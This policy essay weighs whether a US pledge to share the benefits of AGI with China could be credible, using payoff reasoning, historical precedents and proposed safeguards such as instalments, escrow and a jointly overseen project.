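A commitment is credible if others believe it because whoever made it couldn't break it or would be worse off for doing so. A US pledge to share the benefits of AGI becomes easier to break as the technology succeeds. Before AGI, China could respond to a broken promise by speeding up its own work. If the United States then gained a decisive strategic advantage, China would have no way to punish it for breaking the pledge.

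Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer to share the benefits once China can no longer seriously threaten to compete. By the logic of Stafford and Trager's model, that is the worst time to make the offer, because the United States could then break its promise at little risk. Beijing would have to trust it not to, yet Aschenbrenner himself thinks the temptation to break an arms-control agreement would be too great.

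His best reply would be that a country would be less tempted to break this promise than an arms-control agreement. Breaking the agreement might give it control of the world, while refusing to share medicines would only save it some money. If AI made the United States many times richer, the country could give China a great deal and hardly notice. A dominant power has also been generous before. After the Second World War, the United States helped to rebuild Western Europe, including the western part of defeated Germany, through the Marshall Plan. But it was then competing with the Soviet Union and wanted strong allies and trading partners. A country with no serious rivals left might see no need to be so generous.

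Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's plan would work. The plan seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States achieved superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate the Chinese government or overthrow it at an acceptable cost. They also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States. If that happened, Chinese leaders would be relying on a promise made by a government that no longer existed.

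### Rank, weapons and export controls

Even a completely reliable pledge might not be enough, because states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with others. Suppose the deal gives China 3 and the United States 10. If China's leaders subtract half of the difference from their own gain, they value the deal at −0.5 and would prefer a race that gives each country 2.

Tegmark thinks both countries would gain far more from shared prosperity than either could by taking the other's share. A country with a quarter of the world economy could at most quadruple its income by seizing the rest, whereas AI might raise everyone's income by more than that. This is a good argument if governments mainly want wealth, but it is less persuasive if they fear that a richer rival will buy weapons and use them. James Fearon's argument that a secure nuclear force would protect even a much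 poorer country is more relevant to that fear, because a country that feels safe has less reason to care about its rank.

The United States would also worry about what it was giving away, because an AI that designs drugs might help to design biological weapons. It could share the products, such as vaccines or better crops, and keep the AI. It could share models a generation or two old, models that do only one job, or access that it monitors and can withdraw. Each of these options makes the offer safer for the United States but makes China more dependent on American goodwill. Giving China a copy of the weights would avoid that dependence, but it could make China a stronger military rival. Some critics of Aschenbrenner accept this and argue for sharing some power over the most capable systems as well as their benefits.

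US export controls on chips also make a pledge to share benefits hard for China to believe. Amodei's strategy openly combines restrictions with a pledge, offering benefits to countries that join a coalition and blocking supplies to those that do not. Suppliers under the NPT similarly refused help to some countries to make that help worth having. Export controls are therefore compatible with a pledge if the US government says what China must do to have them lifted. Without such conditions, Chinese leaders can only conclude that the United States wants China to have less.

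Even a genuine offer can offend, as Howard Lutnick's remark about the H20 chip apparently did. If Americans begin an offer by announcing China's defeat, it could offend just as much. Chinese leaders would also learn from it that Americans expect the winner to have everything worth sharing, which is the belief most likely to make them race.

### Making the promise harder to break

American officials could judge a pledge to share the benefits by imagining that Beijing had made it. Suppose China announced that it would build AGI first, asked the United States to abandon its own attempt, and promised to share the peaceful benefits later. Washington would presumably refuse unless it got some benefits in advance and some say in what happened next. China is likely to want the same from the United States.

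The simplest remedy is to start sharing the benefits early, in instalments. In the payoff model, a pledge worth 3 had to be two-thirds credible when China was sure that the United States would race. If China received 1 of the 3 immediately and could keep it whatever happened, the remaining promise would need to be only half credible. Instalments also create a record of promises kept. They would work best on a fixed schedule, as in one version of Stafford and Trager's model, so that China would notice a missed delivery while it could still respond.

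Research on keeping AI under control would be a sensible first benefit to share. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so the United States would want China to have the solutions. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think sharing safety research would also signal a wish to avoid a race. The signal might be weak, since a country racing as fast as it could would have the same reason to share. Sharing this research would also do little to reassure Chinese leaders about what would happen if China lost the race.

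Laws could make breaking the promise more embarrassing and somewhat slower. Congress could require companies to set aside part of their computing power or profits for other countries, or the Senate could approve a treaty. But Chinese leaders would remember that Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. American courts could hold a U.S. company to its obligations, but they would be much less able to force a president to help China.

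The United States could give a third party something valuable to hold in advance, as Eisenhower wanted an agency to hold uranium. This could be money, chips in a neutral country, or a copy of a model that the third party would release if the United States broke the agreement. Money would keep its value best. If AI was improving quickly, a stored model would soon be out of date, so the third party would need each new version, and the United States would have to trust it to protect them from theft.

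Shared ownership would protect a rival most, because the rival could see the work and take part in decisions before anyone had won. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers an AGI project that several governments would sponsor and oversee. The paper focuses on coalitions of democracies that include the United States, and such a project would reassure American allies more than China. Including China would give it real influence over the project, which many Americans who want to win the race would see as a defeat.

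None of these arrangements could reliably bind a country whose AI let it ignore every other country's courts, armies and agencies. They could work if the advantage from AGI grew slowly or remained limited, but then losing the race would also be less frightening. A pledge is therefore hardest to believe when China would need it most. It would be more believable if Washington began sharing before anyone knew who would win, while it still had something to fear from a Chinese refusal to cooperate.
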